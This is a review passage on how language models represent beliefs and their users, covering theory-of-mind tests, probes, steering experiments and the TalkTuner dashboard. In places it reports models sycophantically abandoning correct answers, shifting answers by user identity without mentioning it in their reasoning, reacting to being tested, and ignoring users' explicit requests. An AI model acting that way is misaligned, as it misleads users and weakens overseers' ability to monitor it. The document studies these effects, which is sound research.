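Language models can pass many tests of belief without tracking anyone's beliefs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude answered every question about three versions of the Sally-Anne story correctly, but warns that they may already have known the test. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tests could make models fail, such as putting the hidden object in a transparent bag so that nobody has a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reply that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical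 world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not work out that people can see into them, even if it can represent what people believe.

Questions with more levels of belief can also be easier than they look. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four were watching together when the cake was last moved, the answer is where it is now. In Hi-ToM, an older test, only 2.5 per cent of the questions with four levels of belief depended on four separate events. In 85 per cent, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer levels.

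You et al. wrote 1,000 questions in which each level depends on a different event. When the models had to answer directly, their scores fell sharply as the number of levels increased.

| Model | One level | Two levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

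With extended reasoning, the average score at four levels was 60.5 per cent. People also did badly, scoring 33.3 per cent over all levels, though they had to answer from memory. Low scores at four levels are therefore weak evidence that a model can't track beliefs at all. A user model depends most on the first level, which is what the user believes. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 5.5's score at that level to 93 per cent on the narrative half of the test.

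The errors suggest that models look beliefs up and sometimes stop too early. On four-level questions, 75 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen3-32B's would have been correct for a question with fewer levels. You et al. hid one paragraph at a time and found that these answers usually depended on the paragraph that answers the shorter question.

The best evidence that models track beliefs comes from experiments that change activations, because a model's familiarity with a famous test can't easily explain answers like Llama's "beer". Steele and colleagues also designed their stories so that repeating the last colour, or the only colour, would give the wrong answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, tested 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knows.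 But researchers identified the detailed mechanisms using simple stories that make explicit who saw what. Current models probably track beliefs in such stories, though how far this extends to less orderly text is uncertain.

### From a character to the user

In a conversation, unlike in these stories, no narrator states the facts, so the model has to compare the user's beliefs with what it learned in training. The person who holds the beliefs is also the one asking the question. Zhu, Prakash, Steele and their colleagues studied only characters' beliefs, so their findings may not apply to users.

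Behavioural tests suggest that language models have more trouble recognising a user's false beliefs than a third person's. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models a statement of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. Fifteen models averaged 92.1 per cent accuracy when X was true and 54.4 per cent when it was false. When a false belief belonged to a third person, they averaged 80.7 per cent. The group later tested 24 models for *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

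A model that answers "no" may have registered the belief but answered whether X is true instead. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) examines this in ten open-weight models, including the recent Qwen 3.5. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked the facts 43 per cent of the time. On false claims, they answered correctly 25 per cent of the time when they did this and 76 per cent when they did not. The researchers then told the models either to check the facts or not to. The table gives the accuracy on false claims.

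| The user's wording | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models often had the information. But the right answer was always "yes", so an instruction that only made them more agreeable would also have raised the scores. A second experiment addresses this objection for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. When Nguyen and Salim reduced its attention to the claim while it was answering, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy on the question "Is it true that X?", where the right answer was "no", fell only from 83 to 80 per cent.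 The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude, so the high error rates from 2024 and 2025 may not hold for the best current systems. For the models they did test, asking what the user believes is an unreliable way to inspect the system's model of the user, because the answer may state the facts instead.

### Where the user's opinion changes the answer

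The opposite error is sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer to agree with the user's mistaken belief. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that the model's preferred answer shifts towards the user's opinion in the later layers. When they copied activations into those layers from a run whose prompt left out the opinion, the model agreed with the user less often. Copying in the other direction made it agree more.

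The user's opinion affects the model's processing before the model retrieves an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the Harvard dashboard) tested this with multiple-choice science questions in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers "helium" but switches to "hydrogen" when the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". The researchers copied the last token's activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the right answer from about layer 12, although the model doesn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. When they swapped the letters of two options instead of adding an opinion, copying had almost no effect before layer 17. The early effect therefore comes from the user's opinion and not from the ordinary process of choosing a letter.

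A small set of attention heads carries this signal. Probes on these heads could read the answer the user favoured, but not the correct one. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the signal. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of giving its name or letter, eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same, so the heads do more than copy a word.

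This is the closest thing in these studies to a separate entry for a live user's belief. The model holds the user's answer apart from its own for a while, then uses it to choose what to report as fact. The Toulouse robot, by contrast, can record a person's false belief without changing its own record of the world. The main experiments varied how the user expressed the opinion but not whose opinion it was, so the heads may carry any answer the prompt recommends, whether or not the user believes it.

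Users can also change a model's answer without stating a belief. When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user stated a belief. Several of the others held the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. Switching off the heads that carry opinions might therefore not stop the model from abandoning correct answers when its user sounds doubtful.

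## Checking whether a readout is true to the model

A probe can be right about users 98 per cent of the time without showing that the model represents anything about them. Its accuracy may come from the wording of the conversation, or from a pattern found only in artificial data. Even a readout that correctly reports what a model represents can mislead, because the model may not use that information when it answers, or may use other information that the readout omits.

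### The wording of the conversation

Chen and colleagues took the accuracy of their probes as evidence that LLaMa2Chat-13B builds a model of its user. In October 2026, Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, checked how much of that accuracy could be reached without a language model. For *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg trained a classifier on the text of the same conversations. It counted single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters, gave less weight to common ones, and learned which ones went with each label. Garg calls the resulting accuracy the floor. A probe that scores no higher doesn't show that the activations contain anything beyond these word and character patterns.

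| Attribute | Floor (wording alone) | Probe with the added sentence | Probe without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four probes that used the added sentence are within the floor's margin of error, and the four without it are below the floor. To compare probes across different tasks, Garg also sets a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows, and calculates how much of the gap a probe recovers:

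U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, the gender probe recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. But that gap is only eight conversations in a hundred, and the floor is uncertain by two or three, so Garg relies on the raw scores here.

The method doesn't discredit probes in general. Other researchers had trained probes on comparisons between numbers to recognise true statements, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97 on that test, where the floor was 0.49, no better than a coin toss.

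In the conversations about user attributes, the user's own messages contained the cues, which alone gave a floor of 0.91 to 0.98. Some of the cues were habits of the model that wrote the messages. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by LLaMa2Chat, the floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Garg cautions that none of this shows that the user model is absent. A language model learns about its user only from the conversation, so a perfect user model and a word count would both score close to 1 on conversations written to display the attribute, and these scores can't be used to distinguish them.

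Neplenbroek and colleagues had already objected in 2025 that these conversations convey users' attributes mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. They trained their own probes only on introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", including some that revealed nothing about the user. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Even when the user had stated no identity, stereotypical topics shifted the readings in all three models tested, most of all for gender and race. The introductions didn't mention beer or clothing design, so the probes can't have learned to link those topics to an identity from the words in their training data. But the model might associate beer with men without inferring that this user is a man.

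Intervention is a stronger reply, because a word count outside the model can't change the model's answers. For *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yueru Yan, Siqi Wu and Thai Le used sets of dialogues that followed the same topics and differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a slang phrase. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. The more a cue changed the activations, the more it changed the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The researchers then weakened the direction v that they associated with a cue:

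h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here h is the model's activations, and α = 1 deletes the direction exactly. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the race direction at α = 5 lowered the share of race-stereotyped films by up to 13 percentage points, while subtracting a random direction changed it by 0.1 points. The race direction therefore affects the output. But α = 5 goes beyond deletion and leaves four times the original amount pointing the opposite way.

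An effect on the output also doesn't prove that the direction is labeled correctly. In dialogues with cues for both race and age, weakening the race direction also lowered the share of age-stereotyped films by about 10 percentage points. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge that a demographic cue also introduces a topic. A model that recommends a film about Black history after a chat about Kwanzaa may be continuing the topic rather than judging who the user is.

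### Cues that exist only in test data

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* reports that probes trained on stated cues did badly on natural conversations, and takes the 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues as its example. The table gives the F1 scores for all three models. Guessing would score about 0.34.

| Model | Stated cues → stated cues | Stated cues → natural conversations | Natural conversations → stated cues | Natural conversations → natural conversations |
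|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each arrow points from the training data to the test data. Training on natural conversations gave a lower best score, but the result held up much better on the other kind of data.

The near-perfect scores were also easier to get than they look. The researchers wrote four phrasings for each value of an attribute, such as "I don't have much money", and added them to the start of 100 everyday tasks. They kept 30 per cent of the tasks for testing but reused the phrasings, so a probe could succeed by recognising sentences it had seen in training, and a classifier using only word counts would probably have done equally well.

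Some of what the probes learned from stated cues did carry over to natural conversations. They scored about 0.66 on a measure of how well a probe ranks the conversations, where 0.5 is chance, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.92. The Munich group wrote its own cues and trained its own probes, so its result is stronger evidence against training on stated cues than against Neplenbroek and colleagues' findings.

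Training on natural conversations, the obvious remedy, doesn't answer the objection about wording. The Munich group compared its probes with probes trained on random numbers, but not with a classifier that sees only the text. Testing such a classifier on these conversations would show how much of the 0.70 depends on the model's activations.

### Information the model doesn't use

A readout can be accurate and still have no bearing on the answer the user gets. In August 2026, a forum user published a small, informal test of this with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary, and the tester then asked the model to estimate the user's income.

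Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, roughly a tenfold difference. Its salary advice was about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second, a difference of about 2 per cent. Claude's answers followed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give an income figure but named Aspen and boarding school as cues.

The models may have estimated each user's wealth before giving salary advice and not used the estimate. That may be good behaviour, since a fair salary depends on the job and not on whether the applicant went to boarding school. But the tester asked about income only after the advice, so Gemini may have made its estimate only then. Reading the activations during the salary answer could show which happened, but outsiders can't do that with these models. The comparison also rests on one pair of invented users.

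Recommendations for books and travel did change. Users who opened with "hii" and a smiling emoji were more likely to get romance novels, while those who made the same request bluntly were more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. When asked, the models described the first kind of user as probably a woman. Travel tips emphasized safety and wellness more for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife more for users who seemed masculine. The emoji could also have suggested a playful mood, which might lead to romance novels without any guess about gender.

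The tester suspects that training has taught these models to ignore a user's identity when using it would look like discrimination, but to use it when that would look like matching the user's taste. The flight experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues fits this only partly, because some agents ignored wealthy users' explicit requests for the cheapest ticket. An inspector has to check a reading of "high income" against a particular task, because whether it should worry the user depends on the request.

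### Effects the model doesn't mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it without access to activations. Zhong and colleagues examined whether this text reveals the influence of the user's identity. They simulated 280 users through the email address, folder name and memory file that Claude Code shows Claude. The users were divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities, and invented members of the general public. Every user presented the same items, about 100 for each of four tasks. The table shows how Claude's average response to the well-known AI figures differed from its average response to the general public.

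| Task | What the researchers measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to do in an ethical dilemma | Claude's confidence that it would really act that way | −1.4 percentage points |
| Look at a very hard exam question without solving it | Claude's estimate of its chance of solving it | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10 | The grade | −0.11 points |
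| Respond to a request that might be harmful | How often Claude refused | About the same |

These averages are small, but the differences for some individuals were much larger. On the borderline requests, Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to show suspicion towards Amanda Askell than towards the general public, and 8.1 points more likely to give her substantive help. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to show suspicion and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. Safety researchers were 23 of the 280 users but accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues stress that the effects are not evidence about the people themselves and are almost certainly an accident of training.

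A second model checked Claude's reasoning in 14,066 trials and found a reference to a recognisable user in only 0.84 per cent of them. For the Claude Sonnet models in the main test, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left some references out. However, the comparison of 24 models showed a similar pattern. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64 per cent of its reasoning texts, but in almost every model family the newer versions mentioned the user far less often than the older ones, without a matching decrease in the effects on their answers.

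The omission needn't mean that the reasoning is dishonest. When the researchers switched reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence still fell by 5.0 points for Askell, compared with 5.5 points with reasoning on, so most of the effect must arise outside the written text. In another experiment, the researchers stated that an unknown user's job was to test Claude for misaligned behaviour. Claude's confidence also fell, but its reasoning mentioned the user or the possibility of a test far more often, and switching reasoning off weakened the effect much more. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore reveal the influence of information that the model deliberates about, but not that of a name it merely recognises.

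In small pilot tests, the effect did not appear on tasks with more clear-cut answers, and three of four detailed grading rubrics removed the difference in grades. When the researchers repeated the study with GLM-5.2, safety researchers again had most of the largest effects, but Askell came only 45th. The tasks measured single responses to fixed prompts, not conduct over a long piece of work. Still, a dashboard for age, gender and income would have missed the effect. The researchers found it by changing only the user's identity and comparing the answers, which anyone with access to the chat can do. They also point out that safety tests usually involve invented people and companies, and so may miss behaviour that depends on a real name.

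### What it takes to call a state a belief

Researchers often say that a model "believes" its user is a woman or a beginner. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. The paper is about a model's beliefs about whether statements are true, but the conditions also apply to beliefs about users. The last column of the table applies them to the belief that the user is a beginner.

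| Condition | What it requires | A test for "the user is a beginner" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is usually right where the model ought to know | Users who have plainly stated how experienced they are |
| Coherence | The reading survives rewording and fits with related readings | "Beginner" should rule out "expert" |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | Cooking as well as programming |
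| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Changing the state changes how it explains things |

A state can meet each condition to some degree, and no single condition is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe for truth that scored over 80 per cent on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. It had learned something that correlated with truth in the original list. Coherence doesn't rule out such substitutes either, because "most Westerners believe this" is about as consistent as "this is true". In a user model, "writes like a graduate" could similarly stand in for "is a graduate", and Garg's floor can help catch that.

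Herrmann and Levinstein require a readout to be accurate only where the model has good evidence, to establish that the method reads beliefs at all. An inspector can then apply the method to cases where the model may be wrong. The accuracy requirement is compatible with the Munich group's argument that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. They consider this condition redundant for beliefs about truth, but it deserves a separate test for user models, because a readout that always matched the real user would hide the model's mistakes.

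How a model uses its beliefs about the user matters most for manipulation, and it is hard to verify. Accurate beliefs would help a model either inform the user or deceive them, though it would act on those beliefs in opposite ways. Changing the internal state that holds these beliefs and checking whether the answers change can show that the model uses the state, but not every purpose it serves.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the activations aside and ask whether attributing a belief helps to predict what a model does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case, they asked for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. They then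 tested whether one number per case, the degree of belief z, could account for all 16 answers. For a decision, they assume that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

where p is the probability that the model takes the action. The researchers estimate α and β for each question and keep β positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They infer z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others.

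For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to framing. An instruction to act if the probability exceeds a third and a bet that pays two to one should lead to the same decisions, but weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

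None of the questions concerned the model's own user. Werewolf comes closest, because the model has to judge a player's hidden role from what the players say. Still, for the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This supports asking a model about its user, provided that it will answer. The larger Llama would not when the question was about gender.

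The other finding is that a model's belief can vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning attempt came before. If beliefs about users behave similarly, a model could represent the same user as a beginner in one run and an expert in the next. An inspector would then have to read the run that produced the advice, because a second run on the same conversation might contain a different belief.

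### An audit of one attribute

No single check covers all these problems, so an audit has to combine a readout, a test of behaviour and an intervention. Education in LLaMa2Chat-13B is a good example to work through, because evidence exists for several of the steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that the attribute might affect. Here it is whether the model gives up an answer when the user objects.
2. Compare the readout with a word count and a constant guess. The education probe scored 0.96 and the word count 0.97, so the probe's accuracy settles nothing. A constant guess can also look good. Llama 3.1 8B, when asked to choose between "school" and "university", picked "university" for 94 per cent of the Munich group's conversations.
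3. Run pairs of conversations that differ only in a hint about education, such as a passing mention of a thesis or of leaving school at 16, and keep the topic the same. The model should give way more often in one version, and the readout should be highest where it does so most.
4. Steer the model towards "educated" and towards "uneducated", and add an equally large push in a random direction as a control.
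5. Delete the education direction once, without overshooting, and repeat the paired conversations. If the model was using the direction, the difference between the two versions should shrink.

*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a forum post, describes an experiment that used steering. In each of 1,000 school-level arithmetic problems, the model had given the right answer and the user insisted on a wrong one without arguing for it. In a follow-up, the model had given the wrong answer and the user corrected it. The table shows how often the model accepted the user's answer.

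| Condition | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 86% |
| Steered towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Steered towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random push | No change | 85% |

The random push had no real effect, so the education direction influences how readily the model gives way. Steering towards "educated" also made the model less selective about which corrections it accepted. Without steering, it accepted right answers 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With steering, it accepted nearly everything, and the difference fell to 2.5 points. One reader of the post replied that deferring to people who know more is sensible. That defence would be stronger if the model had checked the sum, but its concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, which suggests it had not.

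These figures don't show that a real user's education has the same effect. Steering can push activations further than an ordinary conversation would, and the experiment neither compared paired conversations nor deleted the direction. If an auditor did both, and the model's answers differed between the paired conversations until the direction was deleted, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction in normal conversations. If the answers didn't differ in the first place, it would suggest that steering along the direction can change the model's answers but hints about education don't.

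The label would still need checking, because a direction that means only "defer to this person" would produce the same table. The auditor can distinguish the two by looking at behaviour that education should affect and deference should not, such as how technical the model's explanations are when nobody has disagreed with it. Readings for other attributes also need checking. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Munich group's edits changed 78 per cent of the answers about the targeted attribute and 37 per cent of the answers about the others. If steering towards "educated" also raises the reading for income, the auditor can't tell whether education or income made the model give way.

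## Correcting the model and what people do with the controls

When the robot in the pasta example records that its partner has learned about the salt, only the salt entry changes, and the planner uses the new value. The stove entry stays the same. The salt entry keeps its new value until something else changes what she believes.

A correction to any user model should change the system's behaviour, leave its other beliefs alone, and last through the conversation. All three are harder with a language model, which has no entry to overwrite. Researchers instead add numbers to the model's activations, and have to keep adding them while it writes.

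### Steering towards a different user

Chen and colleagues, who built the TalkTuner dashboard, used a simple form of steering:

x′ = x + Nv

Here x is the model's list of activations at one layer, v is a direction that stands for a value such as "female", and N sets how far to push x along v. The researchers took v from the weights of a linear probe, set N to 8, and pushed in the 20th through 29th layers.

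For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. LLaMa2Chat-13B answered each question twice, once pushed towards one kind of user and once towards the opposite kind, and GPT-4 had to identify which answer was meant for which user. The table shows how often GPT-4 succeeded, using directions from probes trained with an added sentence about the user and from probes trained without it.

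| Attribute | Opposite users | Probes with the added sentence | Probes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older adult, adolescent | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | Female, male | 80% | 93% |
| Education | College or more, some schooling | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | High, low | 93% | 97% |

The probes trained without the sentence were slightly worse at reading the user but better at steering. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because these probes learned from activations in which the model was about to answer many kinds of requests, not just describe its user.

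GPT-4 would have been right half the time by guessing, so these results are good evidence that steering changes the model's answers. But the test is easy for a correction to pass. Both answers in each pair came from a steered model, and an answer that caricatured older adults would pass as easily as one that gave them sensible advice.

The push could also change what LLaMa2Chat stated as fact, which it shouldn't. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The Toulouse robots keep each person's record separate from their own record of the world, so editing one doesn't alter the other.

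### When the readout changes and the behaviour doesn't

Choi and colleagues used their decoder to correct the model's assumptions about a user as well as to read them. Suppose the model assumes a user lives in Switzerland, and the researchers want it to assume Lebanon. GPT-5.1 writes ten questions about the user, with answers that fit Lebanon. The researchers then adjust the model's activations in 20 small steps, each of which makes the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the adjusted activations back into the model and check what it now assumes.

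They tried this with a decoder that read a single middle layer and with one that read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading. After the adjustment, both decoders reported the new value, but the model's answers reliably changed to match only with the all-layer decoder. With the single-layer decoder, the answers changed much less, so anyone who checked only the readout would have thought the correction had worked. This may be because the small steps find any change that makes the decoder report the new value, including changes that don't affect the rest of the network.

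The choice of training data also affected reading and steering differently. A decoder trained on an older, more general set of questions about activations read users' descriptions of themselves almost perfectly, but was worse at steering. Leaving out the filter for revealed beliefs made the decoder worse at reading but hardly affected its steering. A tool's reading accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for steering.

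The single-layer decoder could still detect a correction someone else had made. Choi and colleagues found sets of 14, 26 and 8 neurons, the individual units of the network, that led the model to place a user in France, India and South Korea, respectively. When they increased the activity of the France set, the model became more likely to name France as the user's country. Both decoders' readings also rose, although neither had been trained on such edits.

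### Changing one belief without the others

Belief Self-Distillation, the method that compresses the model's view of its user into 128 numbers, trains for reading and writing together. To change the assumed gender from male to female, the researchers average these numbers over the users the model takes to be women and subtract the average for those it takes to be men. They scale the difference, Δv, to a standard length, and the matrix B expands it to full size:

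h′ = h + αBΔv

Here h is the model's activations and α is the strength. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* reports tests of 86 such changes on 50 conversations each, using the best strength for each method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes flipped 78 per cent of the model's multiple-choice answers about the targeted attribute. A push of the same size computed from the ordinary activations flipped 21 per cent, and a random push flipped 13 per cent. The advantage over the push from ordinary activations was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B. Random pushes flipped 27 per cent of answers in Qwen3-8B.

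The same edits to Llama also changed 37 per cent of its answers about other attributes. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a rich person is also more likely to have a degree. A robot's reasoning program also draws new conclusions from a changed entry, but an inspector can trace them to stated definitions. In the language model, nobody can easily tell which changes follow from the correction and which are accidental. Some attributes may not be separable. The directions for how far users trust AI and how much error they tolerate were almost parallel, so editing one largely changes the other too.

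The 78 per cent measures the model's answers about its user, and the researchers had trained the 128 numbers to reproduce those same answers. For open-ended writing, they give only examples, such as a story whose main character changes gender. The intent a model attributes to its user also affects what it refuses to do, so a developer can't let the user set every entry.

### Making the model ignore an attribute

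Sometimes a user wants to stop the model's guess from affecting its answers rather than replace the guess. The obvious way is to tell the model to ignore the attribute. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le compared such instructions with weakening the attribute's direction in the model's activations. They used conversations with cues for two attributes, such as race and age, and measured how far each method moved the plots of the recommended films away from those the cue had produced.

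In Qwen3-8B, the strongest intervention moved the recommendations between 2.5 and 9.2 times as far as the instruction did. In Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes backfired and moved the recommendations closer to the cue. But a strong intervention can move recommendations in any direction, so distance alone doesn't show that the stereotypes have gone. When the researchers counted stereotyped films, the share fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings, and the share for the other attribute stayed the same in just three of those. The clearest case was in Mistral, where weakening the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and changed the share of race-stereotyped films by 0.4 points.

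A likely reason for the uneven results is that the method uses one average direction for each attribute, while the same attribute changes the model's activations differently in different conversations. When a conversation contained two cues, the researchers could reconstruct their combined effect on the activations fairly well from the effects of each cue alone, with an average score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. When they used single-cue effects from a different conversation, the score fell to about 0.1.

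The intervention did little damage to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points at the highest strength and 0.6 at the strength that deletes the direction exactly. Yan, Wu and Le did not test whether a probe could still read the attribute afterwards, so the models may have kept the information in another form. They also point out that ignoring an attribute isn't always desirable. A model that stops responding to signs that its user is a child may lose useful protections along with the stereotypes.

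### Making a correction last

These experiments give little evidence about whether a correction lasts. Chen and colleagues tested single questions, Yan, Wu and Le tested one request for films at the end of a short conversation, and the Munich group leaves longer conversations to future work. Steering has no effect once it stops. The model still works from the same messages, which contain the cues that led to the wrong guess and nothing to indicate that it was wrong.

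The software can keep pushing the model towards the corrected value, but then the correction may last too long. A constant push towards "male" would continue even if the user handed the keyboard to his sister, whereas the robot's entry about the salt would change again if the woman learned something new.

### The TalkTuner dashboard

TalkTuner lets the user correct the model's estimates. A panel to the left of the chat shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which all start as "unknown". Each estimate has a percentage for the model's confidence, and a drop-down list shows the less likely categories. Arrows next to each category let the user pin it at 100 or 0 per cent, which steers the model and makes it rewrite its answer. The pin stays until the user removes it.

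Chen and colleagues tried the dashboard with 19 people, who asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, could also see the panel for another, and could both see the panel and use the controls for the third.

After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education matched the participants' own answers 78 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because all 19 participants had college degrees and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a panel that always showed "adult, female, college" would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. Eight participants were surprised that the model had a profile of them or that it was so accurate.

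The estimates were right 58.6 per cent of the time for women and 70.4 per cent for men, averaged over all turns. With 11 women and 8 men, this difference may not hold more widely. Some of the women found the errors frustrating, and one said she was a little offended at not being understood. Men had similar trouble. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the panel showed that it had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the reading was wrong about the person but matched how the chatbot treated them.

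Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, and many did so by changing the settings to see what other people would get. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Another got much shorter answers after changing the education level or socioeconomic status. Three participants found that the chatbot gave more detail when they set their gender to male. These comparisons can suggest where to look for bias but, like other steering results, they don't show what a real user with less money would receive.

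Not everyone wanted the stereotypes removed. The man who was offered dresses would have been happy with conventional advice for men. A control that lets users correct the model suits him better than one that makes it ignore gender.

Five participants said that seeing the chatbot's guesses about them was uncomfortable. Some thought it would be worse for people whom the model misjudged hurtfully, or who had to mark themselves as poor to get suitable answers. Seven were worried about privacy, and some of them expected companies to use the estimates for advertising. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to have the controls (6.0). One woman said of the model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Five participants preferred the control button to writing a prompt about themselves.

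The dashboard both raised and lowered trust. Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when its estimates of them were right, but those who discovered stereotyped answers often trusted it less. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and felt the chatbot had been keeping information from her. A display should ideally lower trust when the estimates are accurate but the answers are biased. In her case it did so only because she could change the setting and compare the answers.

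The sample was small and unusual. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and all had used chatbots before. They used the dashboard on assigned tasks while researchers watched. The study shows what such people notice when asked to look, but not how often ordinary users would open the dashboard or whether it would improve their decisions.

### Displays tested on more people

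In two larger experiments, ordinary users saw readings from a model's activations, but these described the chatbot rather than the user. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people created a chatbot for emotional support by writing its instructions. Before chatting with it, they predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Their predictions differed significantly from the readings for 11 of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more honest and less sycophantic than the readings indicated.

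About half of the participants then saw the readings in a circular chart. They rated its helpfulness 6.0 out of 7, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, 5.6 against 5.1, but this is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because trust hadn't risen significantly more in their group than in the other. Extra trust could also be a disadvantage if the readings are poor, and the hallucination reading tracked the intended level of the trait only weakly.

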